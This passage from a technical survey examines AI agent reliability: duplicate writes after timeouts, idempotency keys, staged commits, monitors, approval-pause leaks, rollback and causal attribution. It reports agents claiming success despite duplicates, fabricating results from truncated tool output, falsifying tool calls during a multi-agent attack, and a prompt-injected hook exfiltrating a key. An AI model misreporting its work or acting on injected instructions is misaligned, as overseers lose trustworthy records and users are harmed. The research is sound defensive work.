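| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executed, then a timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Executed, then a 500 error | 8% | 47% |
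| Timed out and still in flight | 56% | 70–71% |
| Delivered twice | 74% | 75% |

Li reports the ninth model separately because it completed only 87% of its planned episodes.

After an ordinary timeout, the frontier models usually checked whether the call had taken effect, found that it had, and didn't retry. When the request was still in flight, the same check found nothing. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying still caused a duplicate. Almost all of them had counted the documented listing lag from the error, but they needed to count it from when the original request would run, which they didn't know. When a request was delivered twice, the agent received an ordinary success message, so it had no reason to check.

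A listing that omits recent or pending effects can be worse than no listing. When frontier models could check a listing for a write that wasn't safe to repeat, they duplicated the write in 28% to 31% of episodes, depending on whether the listing was up to date. When they had no way to check, the rate was 13%, because they usually asked a simulated human operator, who could find out what had happened.

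Better judgement also helped with requests in flight, where GPT-6 Astra caused duplicates in 25% of episodes, compared with 46% to 72% for the other frontier models. But under double delivery, it did no better than most of the others.

Li then changed the services so that every write that wasn't already safe to repeat accepted a key. In a comparison of four models, this change alone cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys in 98% of episodes with a fault, without being told to. None of the 432 late-arrival retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining late-arrival duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry, for instance by adding `-retry1`. A harness could prevent both mistakes by creating one key for each intended action and reusing it on every attempt.

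Waiting before checking worked well only when the delay was short and predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds and a harness that waited 120 seconds before checking, the call ran exactly once in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours, a one-hour wait achieved this in only 84% of episodes, and the average episode took 49.9 simulated minutes. With keys that the harness attached automatically, the call ran exactly once in 94% of episodes, and the average episode took 1.5 simulated minutes.

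Many client libraries automatically resend a failed request without notifying the model. When Li added up to three such retries, the share of episodes in which each action ran exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The retries can also be missing from the record, because a trace of the model's calls contains one entry even if the library sent four requests. Stripe's libraries have a similar retry setting, whose default depends on the library and its version. The engineer should log each request that leaves the machine, or turn off automatic retries for writes without an idempotency key.

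The services were simulated, and Li chose the distribution of delays, so the percentages don't predict how often real agents duplicate charges. Li added the experiments on waiting and on keys for every write after registering the study plan, and describes them as exploratory. The agents were also told to act exactly once, which made them more careful. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that an immediate check could resolve.

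### Letting the harness check first

A harness can also do the checking itself. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) puts a wrapper around each tool. After an ambiguous error, the wrapper waits, then checks whether the intended result exists. The check returns true, false or unknown, and the wrapper repeats the call, with the same key, only if the answer is false.

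One study tested a wrapper in 300 simulated episodes with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite. Each episode involved either activating a customer's account and sending a single welcome message, or recording an invoice. At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with a duplicate from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. The success rate on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%.

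The comparison favours the wrapper, because the prompt for the other agents told them to retry without checking and to omit keys. LIMBO compared a similar wrapper with agents that were free to check for themselves. Claude Opus 5.5 executed each action exactly once in 77% of faulted episodes, with or without the wrapper.

In a separate test by Mansoor and colleagues, agents that checked but never retried caused fewer duplicates than agents with the full wrapper (20% versus 28%) and completed more tasks (80% versus 72%). The faults could occur again on each retry.

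The published algorithm also has the wrapper report failure if the check still returns "unknown" after the last permitted attempt. An auditor who took that report literally would conclude that the charge had not gone through, when it might have.

Telling a model that its repeated writes will be checked can also make it less cautious. LIMBO's most elaborate wrapper included a notice that it would verify any repeated write. With this wrapper, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator for help in 3% of in-flight episodes, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate in those episodes rose from 50% to 71%.

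### When the agent reports success anyway

Someone reading an agent's final report often won't learn that anything went wrong. In LIMBO's main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained a duplicate, and the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them. In 80%, it also listed no action as uncertain, although the reporting tool had a field for this.

A related problem arises when a tool returns incomplete data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks that used real files, databases and a local web server. They introduced nine kinds of fault, such as a refused permission or a truncated result, and compared the final answers with the correct ones. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agents answered correctly 19% to 68% of the time, depending on the model, and stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact 6% to 26% of the time.

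In one run, the agent received only half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Truncated results like this led to fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the operating system refused access. Agents usually admitted failure after a refusal, but a truncated result looked like a normal one, and they rarely requested it again.

Kaynar and colleagues then added a supervisor that combined a stronger language model with automatic checks of the agent's numbers against the tool outputs. Fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs. When tool results were truncated, the rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. An answer calculated from half the rows matches everything the tool returned, so checking it against the trace can't reveal the error. Telling the agent not to invent results didn't help with truncated data.

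Two of the four agents used Llama 3.1 models, which were far behind the frontier by then. But DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated least overall, still fabricated in 27.2% of runs with truncated results. The tasks mostly tested answers, so the study doesn't measure false reports about effects. It does show why the engineer should check a tool's "ok" against something other than the agent's account of it, which for a truncated table could be a separate count of the rows.

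### Judging a retry by every possible world

An unsafe retry can turn out well by luck, so counting duplicates isn't enough to judge an agent's decisions. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, consider a retry justified only if at least one of these conditions is true:

- The service guarantees that this key will prevent a second effect for this request.
- In every world that fits the evidence, the original request has ended, had no effect and can't have one later.

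In RetryBench, the model's call times out, and a lookup then returns "not found". Because the lookup may be out of date, three situations are still possible. The table shows the number of effects in each situation after the model's decision.

| Decision | Original never ran | Original still in flight | Original ran, lookup out of date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
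| Retry with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Retrying with a different idempotency key gives the right result only if the original call never ran. An evaluator who tested only that case would count the decision to retry as a successful recovery.

Liu and colleagues collected 1,728 decisions on four software tasks. In one experiment, the prompt included the original key, the service's guarantee and a second key that wouldn't protect the request. When the prompt called the second key a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the original key in 10 of 40 decisions, used the wrong key in 11 and left the problem unresolved in 19. When the label was "Alternative key string", it used the original key in 39 of 40. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra used the original key every time under both labels.

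In another experiment, with no key available, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" was listed first. The tasks were synthetic and the researchers chose the wording, so the results may not carry over to other tools. Still, an engineer who lets the model choose the key should test how the tool description affects that choice.

A model's behavior in a single decision is also weak evidence of how it will behave over a whole episode. GPT-5.6 Sol declined to retry in all 128 decisions of a supporting test, but in LIMBO, where it could make up to 40 calls, it caused duplicates in 65% of in-flight episodes. The tasks and settings differed, so this isn't a direct comparison.

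### Evaluating a rule while the outcome is open

When a call's outcome is unknown, a monitor can keep a set of possible states, as it does for a hidden removal. Microsoft documents a testing tool that does this. If a request to create an account times out, the tool keeps one state in which the account exists and another in which it doesn't, until a later observation rules one out.

For the $50 charge, the monitor would keep track of how many charges the requests so far could produce:

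| Second | Recorded event | Possible charges without a key | Possible charges with one key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | Timeout | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 35 | The list is empty | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 40 | The retry returns "ok" | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 100 | The agent lists the charges again | 2, if the list contains two | 1 |

The empty list at second 35 doesn't rule out a charge, because the original request may still go through. After the retry, the customer pays at least once, whatever happens to the original. Without an idempotency key, it remains unknown whether the customer pays at most once until the list at second 100 shows two charges. If that list had shown only one, a second charge would still have been possible unless the service guaranteed that the original could no longer run.

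*Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) describes a monitor for messages that arrive late, out of order or not at all. The monitor gives missing facts the value "unknown" and combines values with fixed rules. For example, "true or unknown" is true, and "false and unknown" is false. A late message never changes a "true" or "false", as with the three verdicts described earlier.

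These rules can miss a conclusion when two unknown facts depend on each other. Suppose both requests used the same key, so that if the original request didn't create the charge, the retry did. The customer was charged either way, but a monitor that evaluates the two possibilities separately gets "unknown or unknown", which is unknown.

In *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022) avoid this by keeping an unobserved value as a symbol and solving the whole formula as observations arrive. The formula here is "x or not x", which is always true. The engineer can add assumptions, such as the service's guarantee that it honours keys. A formula can also be shorter than a list of worlds, which could have up to 1,024 entries for ten independent calls with unknown outcomes.

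The evidence that settles a rule depends on what the rule requires. Suppose an agent may email "your refund is complete" only after the refund has taken effect:

G(email → O refunded)

The refund call times out at 9:00 and the agent sends the email at 9:05. If the payment system shows that the refund was made at 9:01, the agent followed the rule. If a complete and current list of refunds at 9:06 doesn't include it, the agent broke the rule, even if the refund goes through at 9:30. Only a refund made before 9:05 counts, so the monitor doesn't need to know the latest time the request could take effect. But if the list lags by two minutes, the 9:06 version may omit a refund made at 9:04:30, so the monitor should wait until after 9:07 to read it.

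## Holding effects back until they have been checked

The customer already has the email by the time the monitor reads the 9:07 refund list. A harness could instead queue the email and send it only once the refund appears on the list. The queued email is a staged effect, meaning the program has prepared it but nobody outside can see it yet. Staging narrows the gap between calls and effects because a checker can examine the change itself before it happens. For example, if `tidy.sh` runs on a private copy of the disk and deletes Monday's backup there, the deletion appears among the pending changes.

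### Transactions, logs and sagas

Databases have staged changes for decades. A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does, a property called atomicity. A program makes the changes provisionally, then commits them (makes them permanent) or aborts them. To survive a crash partway through, a database can record each change in a write-ahead log on disk before it alters the data. After a crash, it uses the log to complete the transactions that have a commit record and undo the others.

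A database can do this only for data it controls. An airline won't keep a booking provisional for hours while someone else's program finishes running. For long-running work, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas in 1987. A saga is a series of transactions, such as T₁, T₂ and T₃. Each one commits immediately and has a compensating transaction, such as a refund for a charge. If T₃ fails, the system runs the compensating transactions for T₂ and then T₁. The customer's statement still lists both the charge and the refund, and other people can act on the early steps before the system reverses them.

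*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system that may have to recover from a failure should hold its external output, such as messages, until it has committed the state behind it. Otherwise a crash could undo a refund after the customer has received an email about it.

### One task through validation, commit and abort

The owner asks the agent to move the nightly backup from 01:00 to 02:00. The agent has to update a row in the scheduling database, edit the file `backup.conf` and email the staff. The harness gives it an open database transaction, a private copy of the file and a queue for the email.

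| Stage | Database row | `backup.conf` | Email |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the task | 01:00 | 01:00 | none |
| Agent has finished | 02:00, provisional | 02:00 in the private copy | queued |
| Commit | 02:00 | 02:00 | sent |
| Abort instead of commit | 01:00 | 01:00 | removed from the queue |

Before committing the pending changes, the harness checks that the row, the file and the email give the same time, that nothing else has changed, and that the email goes only to staff. It also checks that nobody has altered the row or the file since the agent read them. If the agent had mistakenly typed 20:00 into the row, a check of that call alone would have passed, because 20:00 is a permitted time. Comparing the row with the file would have revealed the mistake, and the harness would have aborted.

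If validation succeeds, the harness writes a commit record that lists all three changes. It then updates the row, replaces the file and sends the email. The email goes last because the harness can't take it back. If the harness crashes after updating the row, it finds the record when it restarts and finishes the other two steps. A program that reads both the row and the file during these updates could still get the new time from one and the old time from the other. If the harness crashes just after sending the email, it may not know whether the email went out, so it needs an idempotency key or some other way to check.

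### What a monitor gains by holding an action

Schneider's execution monitor can only stop a run. In 2005 Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker described a stronger monitor, the edit automaton, which can also suppress a proposed action and insert actions of its own. It holds an action by suppressing it, storing it and inserting it later.

The extra power matters for the rule G(refund → F confirmation), which isn't a safety property. A monitor that can only stop the run must either allow a refund that the agent may never confirm or block an agent that was about to obey the rule. An edit automaton holds the refund until the agent proposes the confirmation, then releases the refund followed by the confirmation. If the episode ends first, the refund never happens. In both cases, the run satisfies the rule.

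For finite episodes, the same method can enforce any rule that a program can check, provided an episode with no actions satisfies the rule. The monitor holds every action until the released and held actions together satisfy the rule, then releases the held ones.

This assumes that the agent can continue without the held action's real result. If the confirmation has to include a refund number, the agent can't write it until the refund has gone through. Hempel and colleagues therefore treat three kinds of action differently. They stage file writes in a copy that the agent can read. They hold a request whose reply would only report success, and give the agent a stand-in reply. The monitor must decide whether to allow a request before sending it if the request fetches information the agent needs.

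Stand-in replies also change what a trace means. A return event containing "queued", or even "ok", may belong to an email that the harness later discarded, so an auditor needs the record of commits and aborts as well as the trace.

### Commit conditions in agent systems

*GoEX* (2024), an early design for agents, checked effects after the fact. Users could inspect what a model's actions had done and undo them, and the system tried to confine the damage. Four systems from 2026 hold back at least some effects until they have been checked: *Cordon*, Kairos, *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues), and the data-analysis agent in *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li).

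| System | What it stages | When it commits | What it excludes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cordon | File changes in a shadow copy, and outside actions in a queue | The combined changes satisfy the policy, outside actions are still queued, and file changes are reversible | Tools whose effects it can't observe |
| Atomix | Irreversible actions and some local writes; reversible calls to services run immediately | No earlier work on the same resources can still arrive | Whether the content is right, use across several machines, and a full exactly-once guarantee after a crash |
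| Agentic Transaction | Workspace updates from each attempt | Checks for errors, the model's confidence and a model's review all pass | Undoing effects that are neither reversible nor compensable |
| Kairos | File writes in a separate layer, and requests that change something at a network proxy | A fixed policy or a separate judge releases them | Harm done by the agent's text replies, and covert channels |

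Cordon checks a task as a whole. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message. Each call is reasonable on its own, but Cordon records that the message came from a summary of a file containing the key, so it can block the message even if the key no longer appears word for word. In another example, a clean-up command stays inside an allowed folder, but the number of pending deletions exceeds a limit, so Cordon discards them.

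Cordon's developers tested it on 45 risky workflows. An unprotected agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 and detected another 5 too late, while Cordon stopped all 45. The developers built these workflows around the risks that Cordon was designed to catch, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar ones. When users approved every risky action, the average task took 31.35 seconds instead of 25.55. After a failed task, restoring the files with Git left a median of 73 differences, compared with none when Cordon undid the work.

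Atomix addresses the order in which several agents' changes take effect. It gives each transaction T a number e(T), and gives each resource r, such as a file, a marker called frontier(r). T may commit only when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or changed.

The coordinating program may advance a resource's marker to a number only after every lower-numbered transaction that touches the resource has finished. If transaction 5 is still editing `backup.conf`, transaction 7 has to wait to commit its own edit. If transaction 5 then changes something that transaction 7 has already read, transaction 7 aborts.

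Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which an email should not have gone out, for example because a later step failed. Atomix sent none of the 500, and in separate trials it released all 500 valid emails. A saga sent 400 of the invalid emails, because compensation can't unsend an email. Two older methods also sent none once the researchers configured them for the email tool. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the emails, Atomix sent 300 of the 500, so its guarantee depends on developers writing a correct effect contract for each tool.

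Atomix's advantage in recovering from faults is less clear. On τ-bench tasks in which each call had a 30% chance of a fault, agents with Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks without leaving anything to clean up. Agents that replayed from a checkpoint did so on 16, and agents using most other methods did so on no more than two.

In Agentic Transaction, the agent explores the data, runs its code and validates the result. If validation fails, the system discards that attempt's updates and tries again. Part of the validation compares the average probability that the model assigns to its own output with and without the evidence from exploration. A small difference suggests that the code doesn't rest on that evidence, but a model can also be confident about a wrong change. Sun and colleagues report a 10.6% improvement over other agents, including Claude Code, in preliminary tests on data tasks. This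 figure measures task results and doesn't show whether the system reduces unwanted effects.

### Using later evidence to judge an earlier action

In Kairos, the monitor can wait to decide on a held change until the agent's later actions show what the change does. In one example, a coding agent follows an attacker's setup guide, which includes installing a hook, a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so a policy can't reasonably ban them. Kairos lets the agent install the hook in a staged copy of the files and continue. When the agent saves its code, the hook tries to send the user's private key to the attacker. The policy blocks that request, and the judge (a person or a language model) then discards the hook too.

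On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced successful attacks on a GPT-4.1 agent from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. Hempel and colleagues also tested a strict version that refused everything the policy couldn't approve, instead of holding uncertain actions for a judge. It stopped about as many attacks, but the agent completed only 42.7% of the attack-free tasks.

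Agents do worse when they must continue past several held actions. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, agents kept 90% of their usual performance after one held action but only 62% after two or more. On a third benchmark, an attacker that rewrote its instructions to get past Kairos succeeded in 8.8% of cases. These benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so Hempel and colleagues connected Kairos through an adapter that supplied tool names and arguments. The full version would have to judge raw file operations and network requests, whose purpose is harder to tell.

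### Actions that run during an approval pause

Many agent frameworks already offer a simpler form of holding, in which the run pauses until a person approves an action. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, tests what happens during that pause in six frameworks. Five of them, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, can ask for approval before an action. In all five, another action could run in parallel during the pause, so a rejection came too late to stop that other action. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for feedback only after a tool has run.

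Khan then generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out when this occurs. All 577 effects scheduled in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 363 effects that came after the approval in the workflow did, nor did any of the 331 parallel effects scheduled for later steps. In LangGraph, at least, a developer can protect an action by placing the approval directly before it. A developer who assumes that one approval pauses the whole run risks letting other actions in the same step run unchecked.

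In a live test, four models worked on three tasks that tend to trigger parallel calls. The workflow had an approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. The action ran while the workflow was paused for approval in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. This happened every time a model proposed the relevant calls together.

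Ordinary tasks may trigger the problem less often. In τ-bench episodes, Khan found 71 batches of calls that included an action needing approval, and none also contained a harmless lookup. But when tasks called for two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o issued both calls at once in all 500 runs, so a company can't rely on models to make such calls one at a time.

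### Effects after cancellation, and an external gate

Cancelling a run doesn't always stop its tools either. In all five Python frameworks Khan tested, a tool running on a separate thread could finish its work after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Timeout behavior varied more. Some frameworks let an action take effect after they had reported the timeout, CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late action had taken effect, and the OpenAI Agents SDK didn't allow a timeout on a tool it couldn't interrupt. An auditor should therefore treat the outcome of a cancelled call as unknown, like that of a timed-out one.

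Resuming a run can also repeat an effect. LangGraph restarts a paused step from its beginning, so if the step sends an email and then asks for approval, the email goes out again when the run resumes.

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that each tool must ask for permission immediately before it acts. The request identifies the run and the action. SoundGate then applies four rules:

- It holds an action that needs approval until someone decides.
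- It never releases an action that someone has rejected.
- It releases each action only once.
- It refuses every later request from a cancelled run.

With SoundGate in place, the action did not go through during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. Khan also proved that a model of the program's logic follows these rules, and compared the model with the real code over 12 million random operations without finding a difference. The proof covers SoundGate's decisions. It supports a claim about effects only if every action must pass through SoundGate (complete mediation), because a tool that a developer forgot to connect can still act during a pause. To reduce that risk, Khan tested network restrictions that kept unconnected tools from reaching any outside service.

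A release in SoundGate's log shows that an effect was permitted, but not that it happened. If a tool crashes after receiving permission but before sending an email, SoundGate will refuse the retry as a duplicate, even though the email was never sent. It also can't recall a payment request it has already released.

### Rollback that erases the record of an effect

Many frameworks save checkpoints so that an agent can return to an earlier point after a failure. A checkpoint may include the agent's history, its files or a whole virtual machine, but not the outside world. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) models the situation after a rollback as a mixture of old internal state and current external state.

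An agent might save a checkpoint at 10:00, pay an invoice at 10:05 and return to the checkpoint at 10:10. Its restored history then contains the owner's approval but no payment. The agent may pay again, and a monitor that reads only the restored history will find a single approved payment. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this kind of double payment on LangGraph.

The opposite mismatch can occur when a framework restores files and history separately, as the coding agent Cline allows. For example, an agent might remove malware from a project, scan the files and record that they are clean. If someone then restores the old files but keeps the new history, the agent may release the infected project because its history contains a genuine scan result for the clean files that were replaced.

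To prevent the first error, the company should keep the effect ledger where a rollback cannot revert it, and record the rollback itself as an event. The payment's idempotency key should come from a stable value, such as the invoice number. If the agent generated a random key after the checkpoint, the rollback would erase it and the second payment would get a different key.

### Effects that nobody can hold back

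Some services commit as soon as they receive a request. Others offer a provisional step that a harness can use to stage an action, such as a hotel reservation that the customer later confirms or cancels. Without one, the harness can only delay the whole request or send it and rely on compensation. Delay works for one irreversible action at the end of a task, but not for two that must succeed together. A harness might send a bank transfer successfully before the second bank permanently refuses its part. Mohammadi and colleagues note that no program above the services can prevent this, so Atomix records which action went out and which failed.

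Compensation also can't reverse what other people did in the meantime. If the agent wrote the 02:00 backup time directly to a live scheduling service, a colleague's script might read it and move another job to 01:00. Returning the backup to 01:00 would then put both jobs in the same hour. Atomix has this risk too, because it lets reversible calls to outside services take effect before the transaction commits.

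A harness can prevent such interference by locking the data until the transaction ends, but other agents have to wait. In a test with four agents and simulated planning, locking the whole workflow caused an average wait of 112 milliseconds. If the transaction had to wait for an owner's approval, the same lock could last for hours. The harness can instead check for conflicts at commit and reject outdated work, which the agent then has to redo. In the same kind of test with a real model, this method rejected three commits per run.

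Holding an action longer also gives the facts behind it more time to change. At 9:00 the owner approves the deletion of Monday's backup because Tuesday's backup exists. The harness holds the deletion until 9:30, and by then the colleague's script has removed Tuesday's backup. The deletion still matches the approval, but it would now destroy the last copy. Atomix can catch a stale read only if the tool's adapter recorded it, and the agent's calls don't record what the owner was looking at. The approval should therefore state its condition, "delete Monday's backup if Tuesday's still exists", so that the harness can test it just before the deletion.

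## Deciding which changes the agent caused

In that example, comparing the backups before and after the episode would show that Tuesday's was missing, but not that the colleague's script had removed it. Such a comparison is enough only where the agent alone can make changes, as in a private test environment. On a shared server, the claim "the agent removed no backup without approval" requires evidence of what caused each removal.

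### Reconciling the backups

Suppose the company has 120 backups at 9:00 on Monday and 113 at 9:00 on Tuesday. On Monday afternoon, the agent deleted some backups with the owner's approval and shortened the retention period from 90 days to 60. The engineer lists the backups that disappeared and looks for a record of each removal.

| Record | Backups removed |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's `delete_backup` calls, all approved | 4 |
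| The retention job, which ran overnight | 2 |
| The colleague's script | 1 |
| No record found | 0 |
| Total | 7 |

The total matches the fall from 120 to 113, but the engineer should compare the backups' identifiers as well as the counts. If ten backups had disappeared and other jobs had created three, the count would also be 113, but three removals would be unexplained. The engineer should list any removal without a record as unattributed, and even one unattributed removal leaves the claim about the agent undecided.

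The retention job removed two backups. One had just turned 91 days old, so the job would have removed it under the old setting too. The other was 71 days old, and the job removed it only because the agent had shortened the retention period. The storage log contains the same kind of entry for both.

### What each method can establish

The table shows what five methods could tell the engineer about the 71-day-old backup.

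| Method | What it can establish | Result for the 71-day-old backup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate credentials | Which account made the change | The backup service's account removed it |
| Transaction identifiers | Which request led to the change, if every service passes the identifier on | Usually nothing, because the job starts without a request |
| Process ancestry | Which program started the one that made the change | The scheduler started the retention job |
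| Provenance graph | Which earlier actions could have influenced the change | A path leads back through the setting to the agent |
| Replay without the agent's action | Whether the change would have happened anyway | The job keeps the backup |

Separate credentials are the simplest of these. The storage log lists the agent's four deletions and the colleague's script's one under different names if each has its own account, but under the same name if they share an account. Separating credentials is harder when agents from several organisations work together, because a company can't make its suppliers give each agent its own account. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes standards for agent identity in the missing infrastructure that controls depend on.

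A transaction identifier is a label that the harness attaches to a request and that each service passes to the next. If the backup service calls a storage provider to delete a backup, the provider's log can contain the same identifier as the agent's trace. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent-Warden* that this works only if every component passes the identifier on, and that an ordinary file doesn't automatically carry it to a program that reads the file later. The backup service could store the identifier with the retention setting and copy it into each removal record, but the record for the 91-day-old backup would then contain the agent's identifier too.

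### From process ancestry to marks on files

An operating system can record which process started which. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, combine this ancestry with other evidence to link a model's responses to events on the machine. Their program, AgentSight, reads the agent's messages to and from the model before encryption and after decryption, and it records system events from the agent's process and its descendants. It uses three signals to link a response to an event:

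- The process behind the event descends from the agent.
- The event follows the response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- A file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the event.

A second language model then reads the combined trace for signs of an attack or a fault. In a test where hidden instructions misled a coding agent, AgentSight merged 521 events into 37 for this model to read. For a team of six coding agents, 3,153 events remained after the linking step. On three programming tasks, AgentSight added 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% to the running time, an average of 2.9%. These figures come from only three runs per task with AgentSight and three without. The case studies don't measure how many links were wrong or missing.

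AgentSight would not link the 71-day-old backup to the agent. The scheduler started the retention job, so the job isn't a descendant of the agent's process, and it ran hours after the model's response. Two later systems address such cases by marking the files that an agent writes. Agent-Warden, the system that Cui and colleagues built, follows four rules:

1. A new process inherits the mark of the process that started it.
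2. A marked process marks every file it writes to.
3. A marked file marks every process that reads it.
4. When a marked process ends, it marks the process that started it.

In a test of Agent-Warden, an agent's script wrote a file, another command renamed it, and an unrelated program read it later. Each of Agent-Warden's two versions reconstructed this chain in all 30 of its runs on each of two types of machine. Agent-Warden added 0.2% to 3.5% to the running time of a separate stress test. The researchers had designed the chain in advance, so the result doesn't show how many false links would appear on a busy server.

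The fourth rule could produce many false links. Suppose the retention setting is in a file. The agent marks the file, the file marks the retention job, and the job marks the scheduler when it ends. Applied literally, the rules would mark every program the scheduler starts afterwards, including the colleague's script, which never read the setting. Cui and colleagues accept some false links in order to keep track of short-lived processes. Agent-Warden can also lose a link, because its marks are in memory and disappear when the machine restarts. It tracks file reads, writes and renames, but not deletions, so the engineer would still need the storage log to find out which backups the job removed.

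*AgentLoupe* reduces some of this spread by giving each new prompt a new label. If a later session reads a file that an earlier session wrote, the record links the two labels but keeps the sessions' events separate. In one case study, AgentLoupe traced a scheduled job to the model interaction that set it up. In another, it linked an agent's action to an instruction file from an earlier session. It added 4.5% to 8.0% to the running time of three tasks, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight on the same tasks. Nobody has measured how often its links are false or missing.

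### Provenance graphs

Engineers can store links like these in a provenance graph, which records where data came from and what happened to it. The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV model provides a common vocabulary. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) describes CamFlow, a system that extends PROV and records interactions between processes, files and network connections in the Linux kernel.

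PROV has three kinds of node. Entities are things such as files, activities are things such as running processes, and agents are the people or organisations on whose behalf the activities run. Labelled links connect them. For the retention change, the graph would contain these facts:

- The 60-day setting "was generated by" the `set_retention` call, which "was associated with" the AI agent's account.
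- The retention job "used" the 60-day setting and "was associated with" the backup service's account.
- The retention job removed the 71-day-old and 91-day-old backups.

The graph lets the engineer find both the program that removed a backup and the account that supplied the program's setting. It also has to preserve the order of events, which CamFlow does by creating a new version of a file or process whenever information flows into it. If the retention job had run before the agent changed the setting, the job would link to the old version, and no path would lead from the removals to the agent.

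A path shows that the agent could have influenced a change, but not that the change depended on the agent. Here, the agent's call has a path to both removals, although the job would have removed the 91-day-old backup anyway. Some paths come from cautious assumptions. For example, CamFlow can't observe when a process writes to memory it shares with other processes, so it assumes that any information entering or leaving the process also passes through that memory. The absence of a path is stronger evidence that the agent didn't cause a change, provided the graph covers every route.

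Newer systems add the agent's decisions to the graph. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust*, PROV-AGENT extends the vocabulary to prompts, responses and tool interactions. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes another system that links a model call to the tools, approvals and resources that followed. It presents these links as relations between records and does not claim that the agent's reasons caused the result.

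Investigators can trace influence between agents in a similar way, by identifying which agent wrote a message and which agents read it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used this method to establish that about 1,200 agents had communicated during a security incident and that about 700 of them took part in an attack. Some activity was missing from the data, and agents had falsified tool calls in more than 7% of the transcripts, so investigators also need records that the agents can't alter.

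### Replaying events without the agent's action

To find out whether the agent's call made a difference, the engineer can make a copy of the server as it was on Monday and run the retention job without calling `set_retention`. On this copy, the job removes the 91-day-old backup and keeps the other one. The copy must have the same files, settings and date as the original, and it must not be able to change the real backups.

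Replay is harder when the agent's later calls depend on the action that the engineer leaves out. Suppose the owner had asked the agent to free disk space. If the agent couldn't change the retention period, it might delete the 71-day-old backup directly. The engineer can replay the agent's other calls unchanged, which tests whether the retention change mattered given everything else the agent did. Or the engineer can let the agent continue from the point where it would have made the change, which tests whether it would have removed the backup some other way. A language model may choose differently each time, so the second test needs many runs.

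Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define causal contribution as a difference between two probabilities:

κ = Pr[harm | what happened] − Pr[harm | the same events without this party's decisions]

The engineer can apply the same subtraction to a single call. If the backup always disappears when the agent changes the setting, and disappears in 5 of 20 runs when the agent can't change it, the call's estimated contribution is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. Hu and colleagues describe κ as a theoretical quantity that nobody observes directly, but investigators can approximate it from traces, replays and experiments that remove one component at a time.

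Replay can also test why an agent made a call. According to *Agent libOS*, a system called AttriGuard uses replay to infer whether a tool call resulted from the user's intent or from untrusted material the agent had read.

### When more than one actor could have caused the change

The replay on the copied server applies the legal but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The 71-day-old backup would have survived if the agent had left the setting alone or if the retention job hadn't run. The agent's change and the job therefore both caused the backup's removal, even though it was the job that removed it.

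But the test fails when either of two actions would have been enough. If the agent and the colleague's script delete the same file at the same moment, the file would still be gone if only one of them had acted, so the but-for test implies that neither caused the loss.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation in 2001 that handles such cases, and they updated it in 2005. It lets an investigator test an action while supposing that other facts were different. If the script had not acted, the loss would have depended on the agent, so the agent's deletion is a cause, and by the same argument so is the script's action. A further condition rules out actions that only appear to be causes under such suppositions.

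*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) presents a stricter version, in which the investigator may hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. The table compares the results.

| Case | But-for test | 2001 and 2005 definitions | 2015 definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
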